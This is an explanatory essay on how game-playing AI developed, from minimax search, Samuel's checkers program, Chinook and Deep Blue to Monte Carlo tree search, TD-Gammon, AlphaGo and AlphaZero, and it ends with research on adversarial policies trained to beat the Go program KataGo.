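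Ineffable's plan is stricter about human data than the paper was. AlphaProof had begun with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, and Silver and Sutton welcomed small amounts of human data. In *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*, the company describes its goal as a "superlearner" that acquires everything from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs "without relying on human data". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, partners at one of its investors, add that the superlearner will use neither pre-training nor imitation, and will learn "in a world built to teach it". Karpathy's experience with Universe is the obvious objection to starting from nothing. A purpose-built world might avoid that problem by offering easy tasks first, so that a beginner earns some reward.

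In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the games programmer John Carmack, and founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. He called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient", according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). Oak Lab wants to build an agent that never stops learning and runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep revising its approximations. They call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". At a conference in Shanghai that July, according to the Chinese news site ScienceNet, Sutton criticised companies for building world models that amount to low-level physics simulators. He said a proper world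 model should be able to answer a question like "If I take this job, will I be happy?"

If the world that Ineffable is building is software, Silver and Sutton now disagree about simulators. Silver would be making the closed world much larger, while Sutton wants to do without one. Both still believe in reinforcement learning, and neither expects language models to be enough. Many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and some at DeepMind, still think language models can go a long way, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

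### Forecasts for the next open-ended tasks

Yao expected his recipe to solve each harder benchmark sooner than the last, but he was much less sure that this would matter outside the laboratory. By April 2025 AI had beaten world champions and most people who sit the bar exam, yet the economy had changed little, which he called the utility problem. He blamed the tests, which usually run without a person taking part, although a customer-service agent has to go back and forth with the customer. They also treat every task as separate, whereas an engineer at Google fixes problems faster as she gets to know the code. He advised building tests that resemble the work, then improving the recipe until it passed them.

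Karpathy told Patel that useful agents would take about a decade, because they could not yet remember what someone had told them or operate a computer well. But Wiblin, a podcast host, recounts that Karpathy dismissed agents as "slop" in October 2025 and was calling them "alien tools" two months later. Agents built on language models had improved faster than he expected, which changed his view of the speed of progress but did not affect his argument about the order of the steps.

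Silver and Sutton forecast assistants that follow one person's health or studies for years, and agents that design and run their own experiments in medicine and materials science. They expected superhuman results in many fields, but no faster than the physical world permits, since drug trials, for example, take a long time. Sutton said in July 2026 that AGI might be 5, 10 or even 20 years away.

Three invented cases make the differences easier to see. None of these people has made these forecasts, but the forecasts follow fairly directly from their arguments.

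| Task | Karpathy and Yao | Silver and Sutton | Wei's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a eulogy | Early, because there are many examples to learn from | Competent early, then stuck near human level unless mourners' reactions feed back | Late, because nobody agrees on the score |
| Running a greenhouse | Later, because growers write down little of their craft | Eventually better than the best growers, because harvests supply the reward | Late, because each attempt takes a season |
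| Proving a theorem | Early, given training on mathematical text | Early, and well beyond people | Early, and well beyond people |

Theorem proving cannot distinguish the views, although it is where AI has recently done best. The greenhouse and the eulogy could.

### Where the camps disagree on the facts

1. Whether an exact score is enough. Wei holds that a task with all five of his properties will fall if it is solvable at all. Karpathy and Yao add that the learner must already know enough to succeed now and then. AlphaZero looks like a counterexample, since it had no human games to learn from, but two beginners at Go still produce a winner every time, whereas a beginner at booking flights usually produces nothing. Silver and Sutton think an exact score is unnecessary as well as insufficient, provided that real consequences correct a rough one. Researchers could test the claim about prior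 knowledge by giving two agents the same scored task and the same amount of practice, with pre-training for only one of them.

2. Whether skill transfers. The strong claim, that checkable tasks stay ahead, assumes that it mostly doesn't. Yao wrote that reinforcement learning "finally generalizes", but most of his examples show one method working on many tasks, which is different from practice at one task improving another. Reed's point about narrow training environments suggests that the second kind of transfer is still limited. Silver and Sutton allow that one reward might produce broad ability if the world is rich enough, because even a simple goal there calls for many skills. The direct test is to train a model heavily on mathematics, then have lawyers grade its contracts against those of the same model without that training.

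3. Whether leads last, in the sense of AI staying further ahead on checkable tasks than on others. On the strong claim, the gap reopens with every new model. Yao's argument implies that it narrows on benchmarks, while the tasks people actually hand over lag until researchers test for them. For Silver and Sutton the gap depends on how quickly the world returns a result. A greenhouse could catch up within some number of harvests, but drug development would trail theorem proving for as long as trials take years, however capable the agents become.

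## Checkers and chess: how far an exact result and fast search went

Checkers and chess are the oldest test of these views. Both games had definite rules and an exact result long before anyone wrote a program to play them, yet programs took more than forty years to overtake the best players. Programmers spent most of that time making their programs search further ahead and judge positions better.

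### Minimax and alpha-beta search

The usual search rule is to choose the move whose worst outcome is best. Programmers call this *minimax* because the program maximises a score that the opponent tries to minimise. Suppose a program has three legal moves and the opponent has three replies to each. The evaluation function scores the nine resulting positions as follows, with higher numbers better for the program.

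| Program's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Worth to the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

The opponent would choose the lowest score in each row, so the program plays A. Plain minimax evaluates all nine positions to choose this move.

*Alpha-beta search* finds the same move with less work. Suppose the program goes through the table row by row, from left to right. After the first row it has a guaranteed 3 from A. The first reply to B scores 2, so B can't be worth more than 2, and the program skips B's other two positions. The first reply to C scores 6, so the program checks the second, which scores 1, and then skips the last. It has evaluated six positions instead of nine. Alpha is the score the program has already secured, here 3. Beta is the lowest score the opponent can already hold the program to, and it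 is used in deeper trees.

How many positions the program can skip depends on the order in which it examines them. If it had started with C, gone on to B and then A, and met the lowest score in each row last, it would have evaluated all nine positions. Good programs therefore try promising moves first. The chips in Deep Blue examined captures before other moves, starting with low-value pieces taking high-value ones, as its builders Campbell, Hoane and Hsu explain in *Deep Blue* (2001).

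One move by one player is a *ply*. If every position offers b legal moves, minimax evaluates b^d positions to look d plies ahead. With the best possible move ordering, alpha-beta needs only about b^(d/2), because one good reply is enough to reject a bad move, so the tree branches fully only at every other ply. With 35 moves per position and 8 plies, minimax evaluates about 2.3 trillion positions and alpha-beta about 1.5 million (the precise minimum is about 3 million). At the average speed Deep Blue reached in 1997, minimax would take about five hours and alpha-beta a fraction of a second. Ideal ordering also lets a program look twice as far ahead in the same time.

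In his 1950 paper on computer chess, Shannon estimated that looking three moves ahead for each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes a move at a million positions a second. He proposed examining only the promising moves, but warned that a quick screening could discard a strong sacrifice because it looks like a blunder. Alpha-beta pruning, which is not in his paper, avoids this risk because it discards only moves that cannot change the choice. Shannon also advised evaluating only quiet positions. A program that stops looking just after its queen takes the opponent's queen will score the position as a queen ahead, even though the opponent is about to recapture.

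### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's program normally looked at least three plies ahead, and further if a capture was pending, up to 20. It took about 30 seconds a move on an IBM 704, a large computer of the 1950s. It scored positions with a weighted sum, which Samuel called a scoring polynomial, similar to Shannon's formula for chess. The most important term was the balance of pieces, with three ordinary pieces worth two kings. Samuel fixed the sign of this term himself. He noted that if he had reversed it, the program would have learned to get better and better at give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

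Samuel tested two ways of learning. In *rote learning*, the program stored the positions it met, along with the scores its search had given them. If a three-ply search ended at a stored position, the program used the stored score, which already included three plies of look-ahead, so it was in effect searching six. It stored the new six-ply score too, which could later extend another search. With two kings against one, however, every move led to a position stored as winning, so the program had no basis for choosing moves that brought the win closer. Samuel fixed this by making each score shrink slightly with every ply, so that a near win counted for more than a distant one.

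With about 53,000 stored positions, the program played the opening very well and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game barely improved. Samuel estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions, and more playing time than he could give it.

His other method, learning by generalisation, adjusted the weights in the polynomial. The program used 16 terms at a time from a list of 38 and replaced those that proved of little use. A copy called Alpha played a copy called Beta. After each move, Alpha compared the score it had earlier given a position with the score it got by looking further ahead. If the position turned out better than Alpha had scored it, the program increased the weights of the terms that had counted in the position's favour. Beta kept its weights for the whole game and took over Alpha's when Alpha won. If Alpha failed too often, usually three times,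 the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it unstuck.

After 28 games, opponents described Samuel's checkers program as better than average, although it still could not win with two kings against one. Samuel reported that a program could outplay the person who wrote it after eight to ten hours of play.

This training made little use of the game's exact result. Almost every correction came from comparing a quick estimate with a deeper one, and the program used wins mainly to decide whether Beta should copy Alpha. In the later tests, it stopped games after 70 moves and judged who was ahead.

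In 1962 (some accounts say 1963) Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. IBM's research newsletter called him a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. He did not win the state title until 1966, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which reprints Schaeffer's account of the game. Analysis with Schaeffer's program Chinook later showed that the game was a draw until Nealey gave away a king. Samuel's program then blundered, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now describes him as a "self-described" master.

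Nealey won a rematch by post, with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world championship. But its earlier win over Nealey gave people the impression that computers had mastered checkers, and most researchers moved on to chess. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman thought it "safe to predict" that checkers would be completely decidable within ten years. When Schaeffer asked in 1992 why a Canadian funding agency had rejected his proposal to study the game, an official began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

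The result of a single game, even when exact, is weak evidence about who plays better. Nealey clearly lost, but a fair measure of the program's strength required many games against good opponents.

### Chinook and Marion Tinsley

Schaeffer began work on Chinook at the University of Alberta in 1989, aiming to beat Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor who had dominated checkers since the 1950s. By Schaeffer's count in *Marion Tinsley* (1996), Tinsley lost seven games in the last 45 years of his life, two of them to Chinook.

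In an exhibition match in 1990, as Schaeffer was playing Chinook's tenth move, Tinsley immediately said, "You're going to regret that." Chinook was searching about 20 moves deep and evaluated its own position as better. Several moves later its evaluation fell to equal, then to worse, and Chinook's team eventually resigned. Tinsley wrote afterwards that he had seen through to the end of the game one move after the mistake. According to Schaeffer, the program would have had to search 60 moves ahead to detect that the move lost.

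Tinsley and Chinook played for a new man-machine world title in London in 1992. Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew 33. For the rematch, in Boston in August 1994, Chinook ran on a computer with twice as many processors, each five times as fast, which let it search at least two plies deeper. Its opening library was 12 times as large, and it could look up the exact value of 148 billion endgame positions. The team's experiments suggested that even deeper search would help little, and that further gains would have to come from better knowledge of the game. The team had also tried setting the evaluation weights automatically, including with neural networks, but no method matched tuning by hand.

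The first six games were draws. Tinsley then withdrew because of illness, doctors diagnosed cancer a few days later, and he died in April 1995. Chinook won the title by forfeit, which the University of Alberta's *Project Milestones* describes as "due to human frailty". The 1994 title therefore does not settle whether Chinook was better than Tinsley. Its lead over everyone else soon became clear. It beat the grandmaster Don Lafferty in January 1995, with one win and 31 draws, and finished far ahead of the field in the 1996 US championship.

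### The proof that checkers is a draw

Beating every living player still left open whether Chinook could lose. Schaeffer's team wanted a proof of the game's result with perfect play. Checkers has about 5×10^20 possible positions, too many to examine one by one, so the proof worked from both ends of the game with three components:

1. *Endgame databases* worked backwards. A program first recorded the result of every position with one piece, then used those results to find the value of every position with two, and so on up to ten. The finished tables held 39 trillion positions, which the team compressed into 237 gigabytes.
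2. A *proof-tree manager* worked forwards from the start of the game. It kept a record of which positions the team had proved and chose which to examine next.
3. *Proof solvers* examined the positions that the manager sent them. Chinook made a quick search first. If that did not settle the matter, a program designed for proofs searched until it reached positions in the databases.

At first the manager treated any position that Chinook scored as clearly winning or losing as a certain win or loss, and outlined a proof on that basis. It then raised the score required step by step, until the proof no longer depended on Chinook's estimates.

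The team announced in July 2007 that checkers is a draw. The forward search took roughly 10^14 calculations, about one for every five million possible positions. It could skip most positions for much the same reason that alpha-beta search can. To show that Black can't force a win, the proof needs only one sound reply by White to each of Black's moves. Tournament checkers has about 300 three-move openings, and the team had to work through only 19.

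Building the databases for up to eight pieces took from 1989 to 1996, and the project then stopped because the next step was too large. When the team started again in 2001, faster computers let it repeat those seven years of work in a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers, Solved!* (2007).

Once ten pieces remain, the databases give the exact value of every position, so a program can check each move as reliably as the final result. In most of its games, Chinook could work out the result within the first ten moves. At the 1994 US championship, officials used its databases to declare a draw in a game Tinsley was trying to win.

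Chess is still too large for such a proof. It has about 10^40 to 10^50 positions, roughly the square of the number in checkers. Schaeffer told IEEE Spectrum that even attempting one would need a breakthrough such as quantum computing.

### Chess from Shannon to Deep Blue

Shannon gave four reasons for starting with chess. The allowed moves and the goal of checkmate were sharply defined. The problem was neither trivial nor too difficult for a satisfactory solution. People generally thought that playing well required thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to accept that machines could think or to narrow their definition of thinking. Chess also suited a digital computer because its squares and moves are discrete. He hoped the work would act as a "wedge" for other problems, including routing telephone calls, translating languages and orchestrating a melody.

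Shannon predicted only that a well-designed program would play a fairly strong game, but in 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. MacHack, the first program to play in a tournament, entered one in 1967 and scored one draw and four losses, according to Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. *ComputerChess History* reports that David Levy, a chess master, challenged programmers for twenty years to beat him before a machine did. Even IBM's team, which eventually beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, was too optimistic about dates. It first planned to have a machine with 1,000 chess processors ready to play him by 1992.

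The machine that beat him was the last in a series that began with students at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s.

| Machine | Positions per second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | About 500,000 | Forerunner of Deep Thought |
| Deep Thought | About 700,000 | First machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, 1988 |
| Deep Thought 2 | 3 to 5 million | Beat the Danish national team 3–1, 1993 |
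| Deep Blue, 1996 version | 50 to 100 million | Lost to Kasparov 4–2 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 version | 126 million on average | Beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 |

The 1997 Deep Blue had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips designed for chess. One processor searched the first few plies and passed the resulting positions to the other 29, which searched further and handed the last plies to the chips. In three minutes the machine searched every line of play to an average depth of 12.2 plies. It followed some lines much further, especially those in which one side had few sensible replies. Hsu calculated in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that an ordinary computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on a single position. Schaeffer estimated that Kasparov examined two positions a second.

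After losing in 1996, the team more than doubled the number of chips and made each one faster. But Campbell and colleagues judged that the machine already searched well enough, and spent most of the time before the rematch on a new evaluation function. It recognised more than 8,000 features of a position, such as king safety, up from about 6,400. Some of the new features were added to fix weaknesses that had shown up against Kasparov or in practice games with the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

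Deep Blue relied on both computation and human knowledge of chess, which complicates Sutton's reading of the match as a victory for computation over knowledge. The team improved both between the two matches, so the results cannot show which mattered more. Six games are also too few to measure a narrow difference in strength.

### Faster machines and better software

Chess ratings give a long record of how quickly programs improved. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) puts the strongest programs at about 1500 in the mid-1960s and 3200 in 2011, a gain of around 37 points a year, and describes the trend as strikingly linear. Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 37.6 points a year between 1957 and 2019. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, estimated about 50 a year over four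 decades in a 2013 report quoted by AI Impacts.

The computing power behind this steady rise grew exponentially. Thompson and colleagues found that programs used about 38% more of it each year, and that a tenfold increase went with a gain of 242 Elo points. The Deep Blue team had planned on about 200 points for the same increase. Alpha-beta search helps explain the pattern. With 35 moves per position and ideal move ordering, each extra ply takes about six times as much work, so ten times the computing power adds only about 1.3 plies.

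It is harder to say how much of the gain came from hardware, and estimates differ widely. According to Thompson and colleagues, computing power explains 88% of the variation in performance. But software improved over the same decades, so that figure, which comes from a trend line fitted to computing power alone, also includes the effect of any software gains made at the same time.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that gains from better algorithms were generally 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware, which would make hardware's share half to two-thirds of the total. For chess, she estimated how much each doubling of hardware speed improved play and attributed the rest of the improvement to software. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) repeats her warning that such estimates are probably optimistic about progress, partly because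 problems with good measures may improve faster than others.

A more direct test is to run new software on old machines. Stockfish, a leading modern chess program, reaches Deep Blue's level on a 1994 desktop computer, according to *Measuring hardware overhang*. The follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, rated the version of Stockfish from that 2020 test at about 3,400 under tournament conditions and about 3,000 with only the computing power of a 1997 desktop, still well above any human player. On this evidence, a supercomputer was necessary in 1997 only because nobody had yet written better software.

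The reverse test would run an old engine on a new machine. According to *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the CCRL Blitz list of chess engine ratings contains no such case. It includes Fritz 5.32, a 1997 program, but only on old hardware.

These figures depend on which computer is used for the comparison, as *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* points out. Programmers write for the computers they have, so a recent engine is at its best on recent hardware, and an old one may be unable to use that hardware fully. The paper adds that some of the knowledge inside modern engines came from running large computers. A programmer in 1994 had a desktop machine fast enough to beat Kasparov with modern software, but not the years of computing that went into that software.

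Estimates of how much speed adds to a program's rating also vary. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a formula from Stockfish's developers under which doubling the engine's speed adds about 99 points, so a tenfold increase would add about 330. That is well above the 242 points per tenfold increase that Thompson and colleagues found across six decades of programs. A study that uses the higher figure will attribute more of the same rating gain to hardware.

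### What the exact result contributed

Chess games were scored just as exactly in 1967 as in 1997, so exact scoring cannot explain why the champion lost in 1997 and not in 1967. Simulation, however, became much faster. Shannon thought it "very optimistic" to assume that a machine could evaluate one position in a microsecond, and in 1997 Deep Blue averaged 126 positions per microsecond. Simulating a single game takes almost no computation, but a searching program simulates millions of continuations before every move, and for decades that took a lot of computing time.

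Computers mastered checkers before chess, although both games have an exact result that is equally easy to check. A checkers position without a capture offers about eight moves, compared with 35 in chess, and players must capture when they can, which further limits their choices. The same computer could therefore search much further ahead in checkers.

The exact score was most useful to programmers for testing their own work. After changing an evaluation function, they could play the new version against the old one and count the wins, without asking a grandmaster which moves looked better. Stockfish's developers do this on a large scale through Fishtest, which spreads test games across many computers. The exact score thus helped produce the software gains, although for most of this history it was people, rather than programs, who learned from it.

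The score also let programs surpass the people who wrote them. Chinook's databases overturned long-held opinions about standard endings, and players had to accept the corrections because anyone could follow the moves to the end of the game. If a panel of experts had judged the endings instead, the program could at best have matched the panel's opinions.

Thompson and colleagues found that weather forecasting, like games, improved steadily with exponentially more computing power. Ten times the computing power improved three-day forecasts by about a third of a degree.

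In checkers and chess, counting the pieces is also a fair guide to who is winning, an advantage separate from scoring and simulation. A program can count them almost instantly, which leaves nearly all its time for search, and every extra ply reveals more captures. A faster machine would help far less in a game where no such simple count works.

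## Go: the same exact result, two decades later

Go is as easy to score and simulate as chess. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and a player who surrounds a group of the opponent's stones removes it. When both players pass, the one who controls more of the board wins. A few lines of code can score a finished game, and an ordinary computer can play thousands of random games to the end every second.

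Even so, Go programs did not beat a player of Kasparov's standing until 2016, nineteen years after Deep Blue's win. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur who also wrote Go programs, gave one of the best programs a head start of 29 stones and still won.

### Too many moves and nothing to count

A Go player has about 250 legal moves on average, compared with 35 in chess. The historian Hansen Hsu (2020), in *AI and Play, Part 2*, gives 361 for Go, which is the number of choices on an empty board. The table repeats the earlier search calculation with 250 in place of 35, on the generous assumption that a Go machine could examine positions as fast as Deep Blue did.

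| | Chess, 35 moves | Go, 250 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax, 8 plies | 2.3 trillion positions | 15 billion billion positions |
| Time needed | About 5 hours | About 3,800 years |
| Alpha-beta, ideal ordering, 8 plies | 1.5 million positions | 3.9 billion positions |
| Time needed | A hundredth of a second | About 30 seconds |
| Alpha-beta depth in three minutes | About 13 plies | 8 or 9 plies |
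| Gain from ten times the computing power | 1.3 plies | 0.8 plies |

Searching eight plies ahead would still have been useful if programs had known how to judge the positions they reached. In chess, counting the pieces gives a fair idea of who is ahead. In Go, all stones are worth the same and most stay on the board, so counting them reveals almost nothing until the end. The lead depends on how much territory each player's stones will eventually enclose, and therefore on which groups will survive. A group in one corner may live or die because of a stone placed on the far side of the board fifty moves earlier. Good players can recognise this, but nobody managed to write down a formula for it.

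Small-board Go and shogi (Japanese chess) help separate the effect of having many possible moves from the effect of positions being hard to judge. Go on a 9-by-9 board has roughly as many moves per position as chess, yet the programs of the 1990s were weak at it too. Shogi has around 80 moves per position, because players can put captured pieces back on the board, but its pieces have rough values that a program can add up. Programs built much like Deep Blue did overtake the shogi champions, but only shortly before *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described them. More moves seem to delay a program that has a workable evaluation function, but Go programs lacked one and struggled even on the small board.

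### Judging a move by random games

In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom combined search with an old idea for doing without an evaluation function, which was to play random games from a position and count the wins. His method, *Monte Carlo tree search*, builds a tree of positions by repeating four steps:

1. Selection. The program starts at the current position and moves down the tree, choosing at each point the move with the highest score under a formula given below.
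2. Expansion. When it reaches a position with an untried move, it adds the resulting position to the tree.
3. Playout. It plays the game to the end from there, with random or nearly random moves for both sides.
4. Update. It records the win or loss at every position it passed through on the way down.

After many thousands of rounds, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

The selection formula, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in the same year, is

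score = w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the program has tried the move, w is the number of those tries that ended in a win for the player choosing it, and N is the number of tries for all moves from that position. The first part favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves the program has hardly tried. The constant c sets the balance between them. With c = 1.4, a position after 20 rounds might look like this:

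| Move | Tries | Wins | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.37 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.46 |

Move A has the best record, but the program tries B next because it has tried B fewer times. If B loses, its score falls to 1.35, and C, now at 1.47, gets the next try. If C loses too, its score drops to 1.30 and the program goes back to A. Over time A gets most of the tries, and the others get just enough to catch a mistake in the early results.

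The win rates use final results to roughly evaluate a single move, which gets around Minsky's credit-assignment problem. One random game provides almost no evidence about a move, but a hundred typically put its win rate within about five percentage points, and ten thousand within half a point.

More playouts do not remove every error, because a random opponent plays badly. A move that makes an obvious threat looks excellent if the opponent usually fails to reply. The tree search gradually corrects this by applying the same formula to the opponent's moves. The reply that refutes the threat wins more often for the opponent, so the search chooses it more often. The move's average result therefore moves towards the minimax value, provided the search finds the refutation.

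Plaat had been brought up on minimax, which tries every move in case a harmless-looking one hides an attack. He recalls how strange it was that Monte Carlo tree search, which deliberately skips moves, worked so much better in Go. But Silver and colleagues note that chess programs using its traditional form were much weaker than those using alpha-beta.

Go programs improved sharply after 2006, reached the level of strong amateurs and then stayed there for years. Specialists expected grandmaster strength to take at least another decade.

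### Backgammon's early success

Random playouts estimate each new position from scratch, and the program discards the estimate when the game is over. As early as 1992, Gerald Tesauro at IBM had built a backgammon program, TD-Gammon, that learned to judge positions and kept what it learned from one game to the next. It used a small neural network to estimate each side's chance of winning from a given position.

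The program played against itself. On each turn it considered every legal way to play its dice roll and chose the position the network rated best. It then moved its estimate for the previous position a little towards its estimate for the new one. If the network gave a player a 60% chance of winning before a move and 70% after it, training might raise the first estimate to 61%. At the end of the game, the program used the actual result instead of a next estimate. Over many games, information about wins and losses spread backwards from the final positions to the opening.

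Samuel's checkers program had also learned from its own later estimates, but hardly at all from game results. A later version of TD-Gammon trained on 1.5 million games and played nearly as well as the best humans. Top players changed how they played some opening rolls after studying its choices.

Similar methods worked much less well in chess. Silver and colleagues list several attempts. NeuroChess, in 1995, won 13% of its games against an ordinary chess program. KnightCap reached master level, but it started with piece values supplied by its programmers. Giraffe, in 2015, played at about the level of an international master, long after hand-built programs had become stronger than the world champion.

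A common explanation for backgammon's head start is the dice. They push a self-playing program into positions it would never have chosen, which gives it varied practice, whereas in chess and Go two copies of the same program can keep playing the same kind of game. The dice also make the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next, which suits a small network.

### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with much larger neural networks. Hsu recounts that these became practical around 2012, when researchers used video-game graphics chips and large sets of labelled images to train them to recognise pictures.

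Go happened to suit neural networks designed for images. Silver and colleagues point out that its rules are the same everywhere on the board and however the board is rotated, and that capture depends on neighbouring points. Chess is a less natural fit because pawns move only forwards and queens can cross the whole board in one move.

AlphaGo used two kinds of network. A *policy network* takes a position and gives each move a probability. A *value network* takes a position and predicts who will win. DeepMind trained them in stages:

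1. A policy network learned to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. It guessed correctly 57% of the time.
2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made the moves that led to wins more likely.
3. The improved network played many more games against itself, and the value network learned to predict their winners.

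The last stage, training the value network, failed at first. A game of Go contains a couple of hundred positions, each differing from the last by a single stone, and all of them share one result. When the network trained on whole games, it memorised them and did badly on new ones. DeepMind solved this by playing 30 million games and using one position from each. Throwing away more than 99% of the data would be impractical in a field where each result takes money or time to obtain.

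During a match, the policy network steered the search towards a few plausible moves at each step. AlphaGo judged each new position by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of a playout, instead of relying on playouts alone.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4–1 in Seoul. Commentators at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake. Its policy network had estimated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a human would play it. Hsu writes that the move helped win the game and changed how people play.

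Lee won only the fourth game, where he played a 78th move that AlphaGo had not prepared for. AlphaGo replied badly, and its estimate of its chances stayed high for several more moves. In 2017 a stronger version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced later in 2017, no longer used human games or playouts. A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

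AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go. Silver and colleagues gave it the rules of each game but no openings, example games or piece values. Training runs in a loop:

1. The network begins with random weights, collectively written θ. Given a position, it outputs a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the result, v, between −1 and +1.
2. The program plays itself, with 800 rounds of tree search before each move. In place of a playout, each round uses v. Its selection score is the move's average value plus c × P × √N / (1 + n), where P is the network's probability for the move, so the search starts with moves that the network already likes.
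3. The share of the 800 rounds that each move received forms a second set of probabilities, π. The program picks its move according to π, after some random noise in the search has encouraged it to look at unlikely moves.
4. When the game ends, the rules supply the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
5. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*, a number measuring how wrong the network was, and the updated network plays the next games.

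The loss function is

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result. The second penalises the network for giving low probability to moves that the search preferred. The third keeps the weights from growing large, and its c is a different constant from the one in the search.

If the network gave a position v = 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If the network gave three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search divided its rounds among those moves in proportions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the second term is 0.89. It would fall to 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched the search's proportions exactly.

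The search looks ahead, so its choices are usually better than the network's first guesses. The network learns to predict those choices, so the next search starts from better guesses. Without the exact result z from the real game, the network could settle on estimates that agreed with each other but were wrong.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
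| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version |
| Wins | 28 | 90 | 60 |
| Draws | 72 | 2 | None possible |
| Losses | 0 | 8 | 40 |

Each match had 100 games with a minute per move. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's creators, objected that the fixed minute and the small memory handicapped his program, so AlphaZero's margin in chess is less certain than the score suggests. But AlphaZero was clearly competitive, even though it examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

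Silver and colleagues suggested that earlier chess programs had gained little from neural networks because of how they searched. A network sometimes makes a large error in evaluating a position. Alpha-beta search can let the worst of these errors determine the move, while Monte Carlo search averages many estimates, so the errors tend to cancel. The effect must be smaller than it looked in 2017, however, because Stockfish has used a small neural network with alpha-beta search since 2020.

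AlphaZero's training took a day or so only because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. The 34 hours it took to learn Go would have been about 19 years on one of those chips. Simulating Go takes very little computation, but AlphaZero also ran a large network 800 times before every move, which takes far more.

### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, learns much as AlphaZero does and is the strongest Go program with public code. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents, which they called adversaries, solely to beat it. Each adversary played frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and facing stronger ones as it improved. It could query KataGo's network to predict the replies but could not see the weights.

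One adversary won by getting KataGo to stop playing too soon. It took a small corner and scattered a few doomed stones elsewhere. KataGo, playing without search, passed because it was far ahead by the human convention that players agree to remove doomed stones. The adversary passed too, which ended the game. But the game was scored under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, which leave every stone where it stands, so KataGo got no points for areas containing enemy stones. The adversary won 99.9% of these games after using 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

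They trained another adversary against this corrected version. It lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,048 games |
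| 4,096 rounds | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| 1 million rounds | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million rounds | 72% of 50 games |

With 4,096 rounds of search per move, KataGo is already much stronger than any person. Ten million rounds take more than an hour per move on expensive home equipment. The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Players had trained with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness.

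### Three defences

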